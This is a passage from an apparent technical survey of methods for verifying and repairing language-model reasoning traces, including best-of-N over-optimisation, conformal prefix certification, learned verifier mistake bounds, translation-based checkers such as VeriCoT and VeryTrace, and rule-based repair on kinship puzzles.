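Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which does not always take the top trace. It gives each trace the weight

$$w = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\text{score} - c}{\beta}\right\}$$

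and chooses the cut-off $c$ so that the weights of $N$ sampled traces average 1. It then draws new traces one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first that it accepts. A trace with an extreme score is only somewhat more likely to pass than one with a good score, so its rarity still counts against it. In the invented example, if the overrated traces score just above the compliant ones, the method would return a compliant trace about 95% of the time for any large $N$.

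The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly the method favours high scores. With the right $\beta$, the loss matches the theoretical optimum up to a constant, and for any fixed $\beta$ the guarantee does not weaken as $N$ grows. But the right $\beta$ again depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, and reaching the optimum takes more samples than best-of-N needs for its weaker guarantee. In tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the new method's levelled off.

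Levelling off is not the same as improving, however. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that the method is too conservative because it holds back every unusual trace to the same degree, including unusually good ones. It also objects that the method rarely beats best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$. Block is also an author of the earlier paper.

Another approach is to subtract a penalty from each trace's score. A small network learns to predict the scorer's internal activations on ordinary outputs from the generator, and the penalty is the size of its prediction error on the trace being scored. A large error means the trace is probably unlike those ordinary outputs, so its score is less reliable. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as computing the score.

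Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 responses per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the predictor only on GSM8K. They tested it on GSM8K, 500 competition problems from MATH, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult tasks outside mathematics. The table gives accuracy at the best $N$ and then at $N = 512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
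| Score and penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevents most of the decline. The paper describes accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with $N$, but these figures still show a 1.5-point drop. On the other two sets, the penalty works best without the score, so the scorer lowered accuracy there. The scorer was a small general-purpose reward model, and one trained on reasoning steps might have done better.

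The penalty measures how familiar a trace looks, so it may miss the many rule violations that look familiar. In one of the paper's examples, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, who does 400 pounds, but a trace halves David's 100 pounds instead and gets the wrong answer. The scorer ranked this trace first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. But the trace also didn't follow the required answer format, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why it looked unusual. The penalty might have missed the same false step in the usual format, and it might also miss "Ann is Carl's aunt" in the kinship puzzle.

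When the predictor was a larger network, it predicted the activations more accurately but selected worse traces, apparently because it could also predict them on unusual responses.

### A statistical guarantee for the start of a trace

None of these methods bounds how often a particular system's output contains an error. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) adds such a bound to an existing scorer. Its procedure, CROP, keeps the beginning of a trace and withholds the rest for review or repair. CROP uses conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns arbitrary scores into guarantees by comparing a new case with past labelled ones.

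The scorer gives each step $t$ a risk $R_t$, for instance one minus the score from a process reward model. For a threshold $\lambda$, CROP keeps the longest run of steps from the start in which every risk is at most $\lambda$. Trace E from the kinship puzzle has risks of 0.03, 0.40, 0.03 and 0.03. A threshold of 0.25 keeps only its first step, even though the last two have the same risk as the first.

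To set the threshold, CROP uses $n$ calibration traces whose steps have labels. It counts the traces whose kept prefix contains a labelled error, and chooses the largest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of calibration prefixes with an error}}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk that the developer is willing to accept. With 99 calibration traces and $\alpha = 0.05$, at most four prefixes may contain an error. If no threshold qualifies, CROP keeps nothing. This is bound to happen with fewer than 19 calibration traces at this $\alpha$, because the 1 in the numerator is then already too much.

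The probability that the kept prefix of a new trace contains a labelled error is then at most $\alpha$. The proof relies on the fact that a higher threshold can only lengthen a prefix, so each trace has a breaking point, the lowest threshold at which an error enters its prefix. In the example, at most four of the 99 calibration traces have a breaking point at or below the chosen threshold. If the new trace's kept prefix also contains an error, its breaking point must be among the five lowest of all 100. A new trace that is statistically like the others is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so this happens at most 5% of the time.

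"Statistically like the others" means *exchangeable*: shuffling the new trace in with the calibration traces would not change their joint probabilities. This holds if all the problems come from the same source, the same model writes the traces under the same prompt, and annotators label them in the same way. Steps within a trace can depend on each other in any way. To keep the traces exchangeable, a developer who applies CROP to the winners of best-of-N must also calibrate it on winners chosen with the same scorer and $N$, because calibration on ordinary samples would not account for over-optimisation.

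The bound holds even if the scores are random, although CROP then usually keeps much less of the trace. Cheung and colleagues tested CROP with $\alpha = 0.05$ on six datasets, comparing random scores with scores based at least partly on a process reward model.

| Dataset | Steps labelled wrong | Kept, random scores | Kept, trained scores | Prefixes with an error, trained scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
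| Arithmetic expressions | 3.4% | 62.0% | 97.2% | 4.3% |
| GSM8K | 7.3% | 27.2% | 81.6% | 5.1% |
| PRM800K | 4.2% | 20.5% | 89.5% | 4.6% |
| ProcessBench | 6.6% | 9.8% | 46.7% | 4.5% |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.6% | 2.5% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| PRMBench | 15.9% | 8.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |

The error rates are all close to 5%, and the two values of 5.1% are within the variation between test splits. The amount of reasoning kept varies far more. On PRMBench, a test set for process reward models in which almost every trace contains an error, CROP withholds nearly four fifths of the steps.

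On PRM800K, a score based only on surface features, such as a step's length and position, kept 89.0% of the steps, almost as many as the best score. This is probably because PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first error, so an error tends to be the last step recorded. The guarantee is equally valid for a score that relies on such a quirk in the data.

Accuracy at ranking steps does not determine how much of a trace CROP keeps, either. Suppose a trace has two correct steps followed by a wrong one, and two scorers assign the steps risks of (0.7, 0.0, 0.8) and (0.0, 0.4, 0.8). Both rank the wrong step as the riskiest, but at a threshold of 0.5 CROP keeps nothing with the first scorer and both correct steps with the second. On GSM8K, CROP kept 63% of the reasoning with the scorer that ranked steps best and 82% with one that ranked them slightly worse.

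Cheung and colleagues also gave the kept prefixes to four models and had them finish the problems. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, this gave more correct answers than starting from the question alone, from the full trace, or from the full trace only when it passed a calibrated test. The largest gain was 5.5 points. A Llama model did 1.2 points worse on both datasets, perhaps because a related model had written the original traces and the Llama model tended to repeat their mistakes.

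### Why a 5% bound does not cover a given trace

CROP's bound holds on average over new traces and random choices of calibration traces, so it does not guarantee that a particular prefix has a 95% chance of being correct. In the pooled arithmetic and GSM8K results, the error rate was below 5% for traces of up to nine steps but 9.7% for longer ones. Within the arithmetic set, it rose from about 2% on the easiest problems to 7.3% on the hardest.

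The average is low largely because most traces had no error. About one in seven of the arithmetic and GSM8K traces contained a labelled error. Among those, CROP's prefix included an error in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on whether the first error came early, in the middle or late. For arithmetic alone, only 8.3% of traces contained an error, which is below $\alpha = 0.10$, so CROP kept every step of every trace.

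Developers can calibrate separately for groups they can identify in advance, such as long traces, if they have enough labelled examples of each. They cannot do this for traces that contain an error, because the score is meant to help identify those traces.

The 5% bound also counts only what the labels mark as violations, so it leaves out violations that the labels miss and kinds that they do not cover. For GSM8K, a stronger language model acting as judge produced the labels, and the dataset's creators did not report how often it was wrong.

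The guarantee can fail when the task changes. When Cheung and colleagues calibrated on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, 14.8% of prefixes contained an error. The rate was 5.1% when they calibrated on GSM8K and tested on arithmetic, but the theory did not guarantee this.

### How many mistakes a learned verifier must make

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a verifier that guides generation, because its verdicts affect which steps it sees next. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues therefore allow the traces to arrive in any order, even one an adversary chooses. The verifier names the first wrong step in each trace, or accepts the trace, and then learns the correct verdict. Their main assumption is that some verifier in a known set $H$ of candidates is always right.

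If both kinds of mistake count equally, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Every mistake then rules out at least half of them, so the learner makes at most $\log_2 |H|$ mistakes, or ten with 1,024 candidates.

A verifier that must never make a false acceptance has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. Each false alarm may rule out only one candidate, so the worst case is $|H| - 1$ mistakes, or 1,023. This happens, for example, if each candidate rejects exactly one trace and no two reject the same one. The verifier then has to reject each trace until it has ruled out the candidate that rejects it. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept every trace until it meets the bad one, and it makes only one mistake.

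For any set of 1,024 candidates, a formula in the paper limits the total to 44 mistakes if the learner is allowed one false acceptance, 18 if it is allowed two, and ten if it is allowed nine or more. The paper also defines a quantity that gives the exact worst-case total for any set of candidates and any number of allowed false acceptances, provided the learner does not randomise.

Rules with a simple structure can be much easier to learn than these limits suggest. In a river-crossing puzzle, a verifier can keep a list of known legal moves and reject all others. Each false alarm adds a legal move to the list. With ten moves in doubt, there are 1,024 possible sets of rules, but the verifier raises at most ten false alarms and never accepts an illegal move.

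### From a learned verifier to reliable traces

Balcan and colleagues use such a verifier to filter each step as the generator writes it. Suppose a trace has ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time, provided the earlier ones are right. A complete trace is correct with probability $0.5^{10}$, about one in a thousand, so by the first formula of this section, eight traces include a correct one less than 1% of the time. If the generator instead gets up to ten attempts at each step, with a perfect verifier checking each attempt, all ten steps succeed about 99% of the time, and the generator writes about 20 steps on average.

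The example depends on the generator always having a reasonable chance of continuing correctly from a correct prefix. The theorem requires this only for a share $\gamma$ of problems, and it allows several generators to take turns, so long as at least one of them can supply the next step. It also replaces the perfect verifier with a learned one. The resulting system returns an incorrect trace on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_s$ of problems, and abstains on at most

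$$(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that training goes wrong. The error rates $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_c$ depend on how many false acceptances and false alarms the verifier can make while it learns, and they fall with more training problems. A verifier that never makes a false acceptance gives $\varepsilon_s = 0$. Like CROP's bound, $\varepsilon_s$ is an average over problems, and it counts abstentions in the total. If a system errs on 2% of problems and answers only 10% of them, a fifth of its answers are wrong.

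The verifier must also train on traces that its own verdicts have shaped. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that behaves well until the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, then starts proposing a particular bad one. Recordings of the generator working with a perfect verifier never contain that situation, so a verifier trained on them does not learn to reject the bad step. With $m$ training problems and a set of candidate verifiers with VC dimension $d$ (a standard measure of how varied the candidates are), a verifier trained on recordings has a false-acceptance rate of at least the order of $d/m$, unless it raises false alarms on a constant share of problems. Training on the verifier's own interactions reduces the rate to about $1/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $d = 100$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the two rates are roughly 1% and 0.01%.

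## How is a broken rule detected in free text?

A model that writes freely may express a kinship step as "so Ann must be Carl's mum too" or "Carl and Bea share a mother, Ann". Detecting a broken rule in such text requires extracting the values it states (state extraction) and deciding whether they break the rule.

Rules that match the text directly need no translation step, but they are brittle. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, point out that such a rule can miss that "2 hours" and "120 minutes" mean the same thing. Translating the text first avoids this but adds errors, which accumulate over a trace. If a system translates 97% of sentences correctly and its mistakes are independent, it translates a whole ten-sentence trace correctly only about 74% of the time.

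The rules may come from a fixed table, a policy document or earlier traces. Some detectors use a model's internal activations instead of its text, but four recent systems, VeriCoT, VeryTrace, PCRLLM and SAFE, work from the text. Each divides the two problems differently.

### How a mistranslation changes the verdict

Many checkers pass a step if it follows from the known facts. A mistranslation that makes the step logically weaker than the original sentence, or makes the facts stronger, therefore tends to cause a false acceptance. One that makes the step stronger or the facts weaker tends to cause a false alarm.

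The kinship puzzle can illustrate both. Suppose the checker has one rule that the mother of someone's full sister is also that person's mother, and another that a mother is a female relative.

| Sentence | Faithful translation | Mistranslation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact: "Bea is Carl's full sister" | full_sister(bea, carl) | sister(bea, carl) | **False alarm:** "Ann is Carl's mother" no longer follows, because half-sisters can have different mothers |
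| Step: "Ann is Carl's aunt" | aunt(ann, carl) | female_relative(ann, carl) | **False acceptance:** the step now follows, because Ann is Carl's mother |

The first error makes the checker reject the correct step in trace A, and the second makes it accept the false step in traces B and C. Both mistranslations are true statements about the family, so comparing the formulas with the facts would not reveal the errors. Someone has to compare the formulas with the original sentences.

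### Translating steps into logic

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, use first-order logic, which can express statements about all or some members of a group. A language model translates each step into a formula, and an automated solver called Z3 determines what follows from what. VeriCoT keeps a set of established formulas, $\mathcal{F}$, which is empty at the start. For a step with formula $F$, it proceeds as follows:

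1. If $\mathcal{F}$ implies that $F$ is false, the step is a *contradiction*.
2. If $\mathcal{F}$ implies $F$, the step passes and joins the set.
3. Otherwise, a language model proposes premises from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them, drops any that contradict $\mathcal{F}$, and tests $F$ again. If $F$ still doesn't follow, the step is *ungrounded*.

A step that the language model cannot express in the solver's language is *untranslatable*.

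In an example from the paper, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The second step of the trace is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". The vocabulary so far includes birth years but not ages, so the first attempt at translation fails. The language model then adds a function for age and produces

$$\text{age}(\text{charlie}, 2023) \le 18$$

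The established formulas give only Charlie's birth year and household, so the solver can neither prove nor refute this. The language model then proposes a common-sense premise, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth:

$$\forall x, y:\ \text{age}(x, y) \le y - \text{birth\_year}(x)$$

Since $2023 - 2005 = 18$, the step now follows, and both formulas join the set.

Feng and colleagues add that if the step had been "at most 15", VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction. This seems to be a mistake, because an age of ten satisfies both "at most 15" and "at most 18", so the step would be ungrounded instead. It would be a contradiction only if the set already included a lower limit, such as that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. Similarly, "Ann is Carl's aunt" contradicts the kinship facts only if some premise rules out being both a person's mother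 and their aunt. VeriCoT would fail the step either way, but a model correcting it would get a different message.

In the same example, the translation drops the year from the last step, so "Therefore, Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023" becomes Qualifies(charlie). If the language model translated "Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2040" the same way, the solver would pass it, although Charlie would be in his mid-thirties by then.

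VeriCoT can therefore detect contradictions and unsupported leaps. It counts every untranslatable or ungrounded step as an error, although the right verdict for an untranslatable step is "unknown". The same is true of many ungrounded steps, because failing to find a premise doesn't prove that none exists. The printed algorithm also adds ungrounded steps to the established set, so later steps that rely on them can pass. As a result, VeriCoT tends to flag the native error and miss the accumulation errors.

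A false premise can cause a wrong step to be accepted even when every translation is right. In the third stage, the language model looks for premises that support a step. For "Ann is Carl's aunt", it might propose that the mother of someone's sister is that person's aunt. This premise contradicts none of the facts, and the step follows from it. VeriCoT can therefore also have a language model judge the premises. On the three test sets, the judge found that 4% to 13% of the premises attributed to the source had no basis in it, and it rejected 7% to 16% of the common-sense premises.

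### What passing VeriCoT predicts

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter consists of small collections of artificial facts and rules. BioASQ asks biomedical questions about research abstracts, and SARA, part of LegalBench, applies US tax law to short cases. The table's accuracy for failing traces is calculated from the other columns.

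| | Traces that pass | Accuracy, all traces | Accuracy, passing traces | Accuracy, failing traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

The paper says that passing the check strongly predicts a correct answer. This is true for ProofWriter, where the facts and rules are already close to logic, but on BioASQ a passing trace was only about four percentage points more likely to be right than a failing one.

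VeriCoT also rejected 44% of the traces with correct answers on ProofWriter, 74% on BioASQ and more than 80% on SARA. Some of these traces probably contained real flaws, as trace C does, and others were rejected wrongly. The experiments can't separate the two because they compare verdicts with final answers, not with labelled steps. The paper therefore doesn't report how often VeriCoT wrongly accepts or rejects a step, or how often it mistranslates.

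Most passing traces depend on VeriCoT's search for premises. Without it, VeriCoT passed only 3.3% of traces on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. A simpler baseline that translated the steps directly had higher accuracy among passing traces on ProofWriter and SARA, but it passed only 10.0% of all traces on ProofWriter and 4.8% on SARA.

Feng and colleagues then gave the model the formulas, premises and errors for each failing trace and had it revise its reasoning, which they call self-reflection. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. The pass rate rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA, but average accuracy only went from 79.1% to 79.2%. One explanation is that the model mostly filled in support that it had left unstated. The share of untranslatable traces barely changed.

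The verdicts were somewhat more useful as a filter for training data. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on Claude traces that had passed both VeriCoT and the premise judge reached 51.1% accuracy on ProofWriter, against 47.3% when the traces were chosen at random. On BioASQ, the figures were 79.7% and 78.5%. A second round of training used pairs of traces for the same question and taught the model to prefer the one that passed over the one that failed. This raised the pass rate by about four points on each dataset but changed accuracy by less than one point. Neither training method requires known answers to the questions.

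### Rewriting a trace as a small program

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates the whole trace into a small formal language with four types of step. A COMPUTE step contains an expression and its result. An ASSUME step takes a premise from the problem, a DEDUCE step draws an inference by one of a few named patterns, and a CONCLUDE step states the answer. Each step lists the facts and earlier steps it depends on. "Ann is Carl's aunt" would be a DEDUCE step that depends on two facts, one about Ann and Bea and one about Bea and Carl.

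A program checks whatever it can. It verifies that every step depends only on facts and earlier steps, and it recalculates the expressions. It also tests every state in the trace against constraints written as formulas, such as $position \neq [2,3]$ for a robot that must avoid a square. A language model judges the deductions, the assumptions, constraints in ordinary language, and whether the conclusion follows.

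The program can thus find arithmetic errors, missing dependencies and forbidden states, but only if they appear in the translation. A trace that multiplies correctly by 15 where the problem requires 12 passes the recalculation. If the original trace contains an arithmetic error but the translator writes down the correct result, the error is lost before the program runs.

Translation happens in two stages because a translator with access to the trace may leave out a constraint that the trace breaks. In the first stage, a language model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. In the second, a language model translates the trace using this list. But the second prompt also includes an instruction to add any assumptions that the trace introduces. If a trace includes the claim that a sister's mother is an aunt, this assumption can end up in the list and support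 the false step.

VeryTrace sends anything its program can't decide to a language model, which accepts or rejects it, so VeryTrace never returns "unknown". How much the program decides varies greatly between tasks. Zhong and colleagues measured this on AIME 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems), planning tasks for a simulated robot, and CLUTRR, a benchmark of kinship puzzles.

| | Constraints checked by program | COMPUTE steps checked by program |
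|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 10.8% | 80.7% |
| Robot planning | 36–43% | 62–71% |
| CLUTRR | 0.8% | 2.8% |

On the CLUTRR kinship puzzles, VeryTrace relies almost entirely on a language model to judge steps written in a structured format. Replacing the program's checks with further judgements by the model lowered accuracy there only from 69.4% to 67.9%. The same change lowered accuracy by seven points on the medium planning tasks and five on the large ones. On AIME, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of only two problems.

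Of the four systems, only VeryTrace has measured rates for both kinds of detection error. In a small test on grade-school problems from ProcessBench, it accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. These rates are close to those of the invented scorer with $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, so here too a pass is weaker evidence that a trace is correct when correct traces are rare. Zhong and colleagues do not report how often the verifier located the faulty step when it rejected a flawed solution. The error rates may also be higher on kinship puzzles, where the program has little to check.

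They also had a language model rate the faithfulness of translations from 400 planning tasks on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 where VeryTrace's verdict was correct and 7.55 where it was wrong. They conclude that better translations lead to better verdicts, but the difference is small compared with the ratings' standard deviations of 0.57 and 0.81. The ratings also don't give an error rate, and the rating model may overlook the same lost details as the translator.

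When the verifier rejects a trace, VeryTrace returns the errors to the original model for correction, up to five times. With a Qwen reasoning model in every role, this raised accuracy from 83.3% to 90.0% on AIME and from 60.3% to 89.3% on planning. On CLUTRR, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 70.0%, but a method that only prompts the model to question its own draft reached 70.3%. The formal language thus helped most where a program could do much of the checking.

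### Having the model write formal steps

Researchers can also train the model to write its steps in a formal notation, which avoids the need to translate free text. In *PCRLLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a model a problem in ordinary language and require it to answer in JSON. Each step consists of two premises, a conclusion and the rule that connects them.

The rules come from Non-Axiomatic Logic, a system designed for uncertain knowledge. Each statement has a frequency $f$, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence $c$, which grows with the amount of evidence. With $w^+$ pieces of evidence in favour out of $w$ in total,

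$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+1}$$

Three favourable observations out of four give $f = 0.75$ and $c = 0.8$. Each statement also includes the identifiers of the inputs it is based on, so that the same evidence isn't counted twice in an inference.

To check a step, a reasoning engine derives every conclusion that the two premises allow and compares the model's conclusion with the closest one. This can reveal an invalid inference or an overstated confidence. The comparison produces a grade, but errors in content lower it only slightly. Frequency and confidence are worth 25 points each, while the subject, the predicate, the link between them, the evidence identifiers and the rule are worth five each. A conclusion that is right except for its subject still gets 70 of 75 points, or 93%. A system that used this grade to pass or fail steps would need a separate test for content errors.

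The translation problem also remains, because the model has to turn the problem's sentences into premises. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace a premise back to its source sentence, so a model can draw a valid inference from a premise it made up. For example, it could replace "full sister" with "half-sister" in the kinship puzzle, and the engine would not detect the error.

The tested version couldn't express the kinship puzzle because it covers only statements that one thing is a kind of another or equivalent to it. A relation such as "mother of" belongs to a more advanced part of the logic. A problem outside this range should get the verdict "unknown", but PCRLLM has no such verdict. An output that the program can't read gets the minimum grade of 0.1.

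The experiments used small Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 100 examples and tested on 100 artificial two-step problems. Even after the team combined the best steps from three models, many settings produced fewer than 20% valid answers at fairly low pass marks. The larger models more often broke the JSON format, for instance by leaving a bracket open, and the team used DeepSeek-R1 to repair their output. Stronger models would probably format their steps more reliably, but the team did not test any. The paper also does not report how often the models misread a problem or how often a step was graded incorrectly.

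### Checking steps against evidence

In some tasks, the rule is that every step must be supported by a set of documents. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) studies questions that require facts from several passages. Each step should express a single fact that fits the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Lake Eden, located in, Canada). A verifier, a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters, reads the question, ten passages and the steps so far. It returns an error type, a diagnosis and guidance before the generator continues.

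No program compares these facts at this stage, so SAFE is closer to a generative scorer than to a checker that applies an explicit rule. The verifier translates the text internally as it reads, so a failed translation leaves no formula to inspect. In one of the paper's examples, the passages mention both Eden, a place in New York, and Lake Eden in Canada, and the generator writes that Lake Eden is in New York. When the generator judges its own step, it makes the same mistake and accepts the step. SAFE's verifier matches the step to the right passage and flags a contradiction.

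The verifier can flag facts that the passages don't support, contradictions, faulty inferences and wrong conclusions. It first tests whether a step is useful, and it stops at the first error it finds, so a step that is both repetitive and false counts only as repetitive. Procedural errors, such as repetition and irrelevance, made up 64.1% of the errors it reported, so most of its flags give little information about whether the step is true.

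The standard version treats any fact missing from the passages as an error, even if it is true. An extended version adds the verdict "missing evidence" and writes a search query, which is more useful than just returning "unknown". Retrieving passages with these queries raised accuracy from 44.9% to 85.8% in a test with one essential passage removed from each question.

To train the verifier, the team had a larger model plant errors in correct traces, and later added 848 cases based on real generator errors. The larger model also extracted facts from the benchmark passages and searched for a chain from each question to its answer. The team removed the questions for which it found no chain, between 3% and 14% of them depending on the benchmark and split.

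Some of the removed questions were unanswerable, but others were removed by mistake. One asked which of two films had the older director, and the passages named both directors and gave their dates of birth. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang show several such cases but don't report how common they are. Because they drew their test questions from those that remained, their results leave out questions on which this extraction failed.

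On 3,000 of the remaining questions, SAFE raised the average accuracy of five open models from 76.7% to 85.6%. Having each model verify its own steps instead lowered the average to 75.2%. SAFE raised accuracy by about three points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, each tested on 300 questions.

Kwon, Yoon and Hwang do not report how many errors the verifier missed or how many correct steps it flagged. The accuracy gains can't replace these figures, because the verifier gives the generator guidance on what to do next even after a correct step, and so can improve an answer without detecting any error. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 66.6% without a verifier, 77.9% when the verifier only explained what was wrong, and 85.4% when it gave only guidance. Adding the explanations to the guidance brought no further gain.

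## How is a violating step repaired?

A system can correct trace B in several ways after a checker flags the step "Ann is Carl's aunt", or it can prevent the step from appearing.

| Approach | Applied to trace B | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the step from the rule | "aunt" becomes "mother" | a rule that determines the right conclusion |
| Return a diagnosis | the model receives the reason for the failure and revises its text | a checker that can explain its verdict |
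| Discard and regenerate | the system deletes the step and its suffix, and the model tries again | the position of the error |
| Block illegal steps | the model cannot write "aunt" at that point | a list of legal continuations at every token |

Rewriting the step is the most direct repair, but many rules only forbid things and don't determine what to substitute. If a robot must not enter a certain square, for example, several other moves remain. A diagnosis works for such rules too, and Bhat and colleagues' system returns one while the model is still writing. Regenerating without a diagnosis works only if the model happens not to repeat its mistake. A model that repeats it 60% of the time needs 2.5 attempts on average, and one that always repeats it never recovers.

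### Rewriting kinship steps from a table

Chen and Ma's system, Reason Popper-ly, combines three of these approaches. It rewrites the false step, discards the steps after it, and gives the model a diagnosis when the model continues. The rules are entries in a table of pairs of relations. For example, if X is the mother of Y and Y is the sister of Z, the entry for (mother, sister) is "mother", so X is the mother of Z.

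Chen and Ma learned the table from traces on two-step puzzles, using 200 puzzles for learning and validation. They extracted a triple of relations from each inferred step that cited two earlier steps. A triple was a positive example if its trace had a correct answer and a negative example if the answer was wrong. Popper, a program that learns logical rules from examples (inductive logic programming), then searched for table entries that fit these examples.

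These labels have the same weakness as those of an outcome reward model. The triple (mother, sister, aunt) would be a positive example from trace C, which reached the right answer, but a negative one from trace B. Chen and Ma dealt with such errors by checking the learned entries against a gold table derived from the benchmark and adding missing ones. Their experiments therefore show what repair can achieve with a correct and nearly complete table, but not how well it would work with rules learned from traces alone.

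On trace B, the system would proceed as follows:

1. It converts the false step to the triple (mother, sister, aunt). The table has "mother" for this pair, so the step is a violation.
2. It compares the triple with the table and classifies the error.
3. It rewrites the step as "Ann is Carl's mother".
4. It discards "Ann is Dora's great-aunt", which depended on the false step. The model continues from the corrected prefix, probably with "Ann is Dora's grandmother".
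5. It checks the new steps and repeats the process until it finds no more violations. The model then gives its final answer with the repaired trace as context.

The diagnosis distinguishes four types of error.

| Type | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | right premises, wrong conclusion | "Ann is Carl's aunt" |
| Missing inversion | the model used a premise in the wrong direction | the story gives Bea as Ann's daughter, and the model combines "daughter" with "sister" to make Ann Carl's niece |
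| Reversed direction | the conclusion is the inverse of the right one | "Ann is Carl's son" |
| Hallucinated premise | the story does not support a cited premise | the model cites "Ann is Bea's aunt" |

Wrong rules were the most common type of error the system detected in the three small models, at 43% to 49% of detected errors. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about three quarters were missing inversions. Hallucinated premises made up at most 2% for any model, but the method probably misses many of them because it flags a step only when the conclusion disagrees with the table. For example, if a model invents the premise that Ann is Bea's aunt and concludes that Ann is also Carl's aunt, the step passes because the inference is valid.

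### Results on kinship puzzles

Chen and Ma sampled 3,073 stories from CLUTRR, with chains of two to ten relations (*hops*) linking the two people in question. The model chose its answer from 21 relation labels. Chen and Ma compared repair with a single ordinary trace and with a symbolic pipeline. In the pipeline, the model only extracts the facts, and a program then builds a family graph, finds a path between the two people, and combines the relations along it using the same table. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

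| | Single trace, 2–3 hops | Symbolic, 2–3 hops | Repair, 2–3 hops | Single trace, 8–10 hops | Symbolic, 8–10 hops | Repair, 8–10 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 39.5 | 63.9 | **70.4** | 18.7 | 33.5 | **42.5** |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 57.0 | **75.1** | 73.2 | 19.1 | 46.7 | **61.9** |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 65.9 | **78.4** | 77.8 | 14.4 | 42.2 | **62.7** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 88.9 | **89.6** | 56.9 | 66.8 | **71.4** |
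| GPT-5.4 | 89.2 | **92.9** | 92.6 | 59.9 | 69.5 | **75.1** |

Repair scored higher than a single trace for every model at every chain length, and the gains were largest on long chains. Compared with the symbolic pipeline, it scored about the same on short chains for most models and higher on long ones. Chen and Ma attribute this to errors in extracting facts, which accumulate as the chain grows. But the lead is uncertain for the two strongest models. Claude's scores at 8–10 hops were 71.4 ± 7.7 with repair and 66.8 ± 6.7 with the pipeline.

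GPT-5.4 still got a quarter of the longest puzzles wrong after repair. If the loop ran to completion, those traces contained no violation that the table could detect, so the errors must have other causes, such as misread facts, pairs of relations outside the table, or a final answer that doesn't follow from the trace.

The experiment also does not show how much of the gain comes from the rules, because repair gives the model further attempts at the later steps, which the single trace does not get. Chen and Ma did not test majority voting, best-of-N, or regenerating the suffix without the correction. The method assumes that changing the text changes the answer, which they acknowledge is not guaranteed.

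### When a language model audits the steps

Most subjects have no equivalent of the kinship table. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to find and repair unsupported steps. Its system, SAVER, first has the model answer in four styles, such as starting from assumptions or starting from evidence. It then selects two traces that meet basic quality standards but differ in structure.

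The model audits both traces for six kinds of fault: missing assumptions, unmet preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisation. For each fault it gives the position, a correction and an acceptance criterion, which is a condition that the repaired trace must satisfy. The aim is to find a trace $r$ that minimises

$$(\text{number of unmet criteria}) + \lambda\, \Delta(r, r_0)$$

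where $\Delta$ measures how far $r$ departs from the original trace $r_0$. A larger $\lambda$ favours smaller edits. The system then audits the result again, for up to ten rounds.

In one example, the question was about the seating capacity of an arena. One trace estimated 3,500 to 4,000 and chose 3,700, which the auditor flagged as an unjustified inference. The repair replaced the guess with a figure from a retrieved source.

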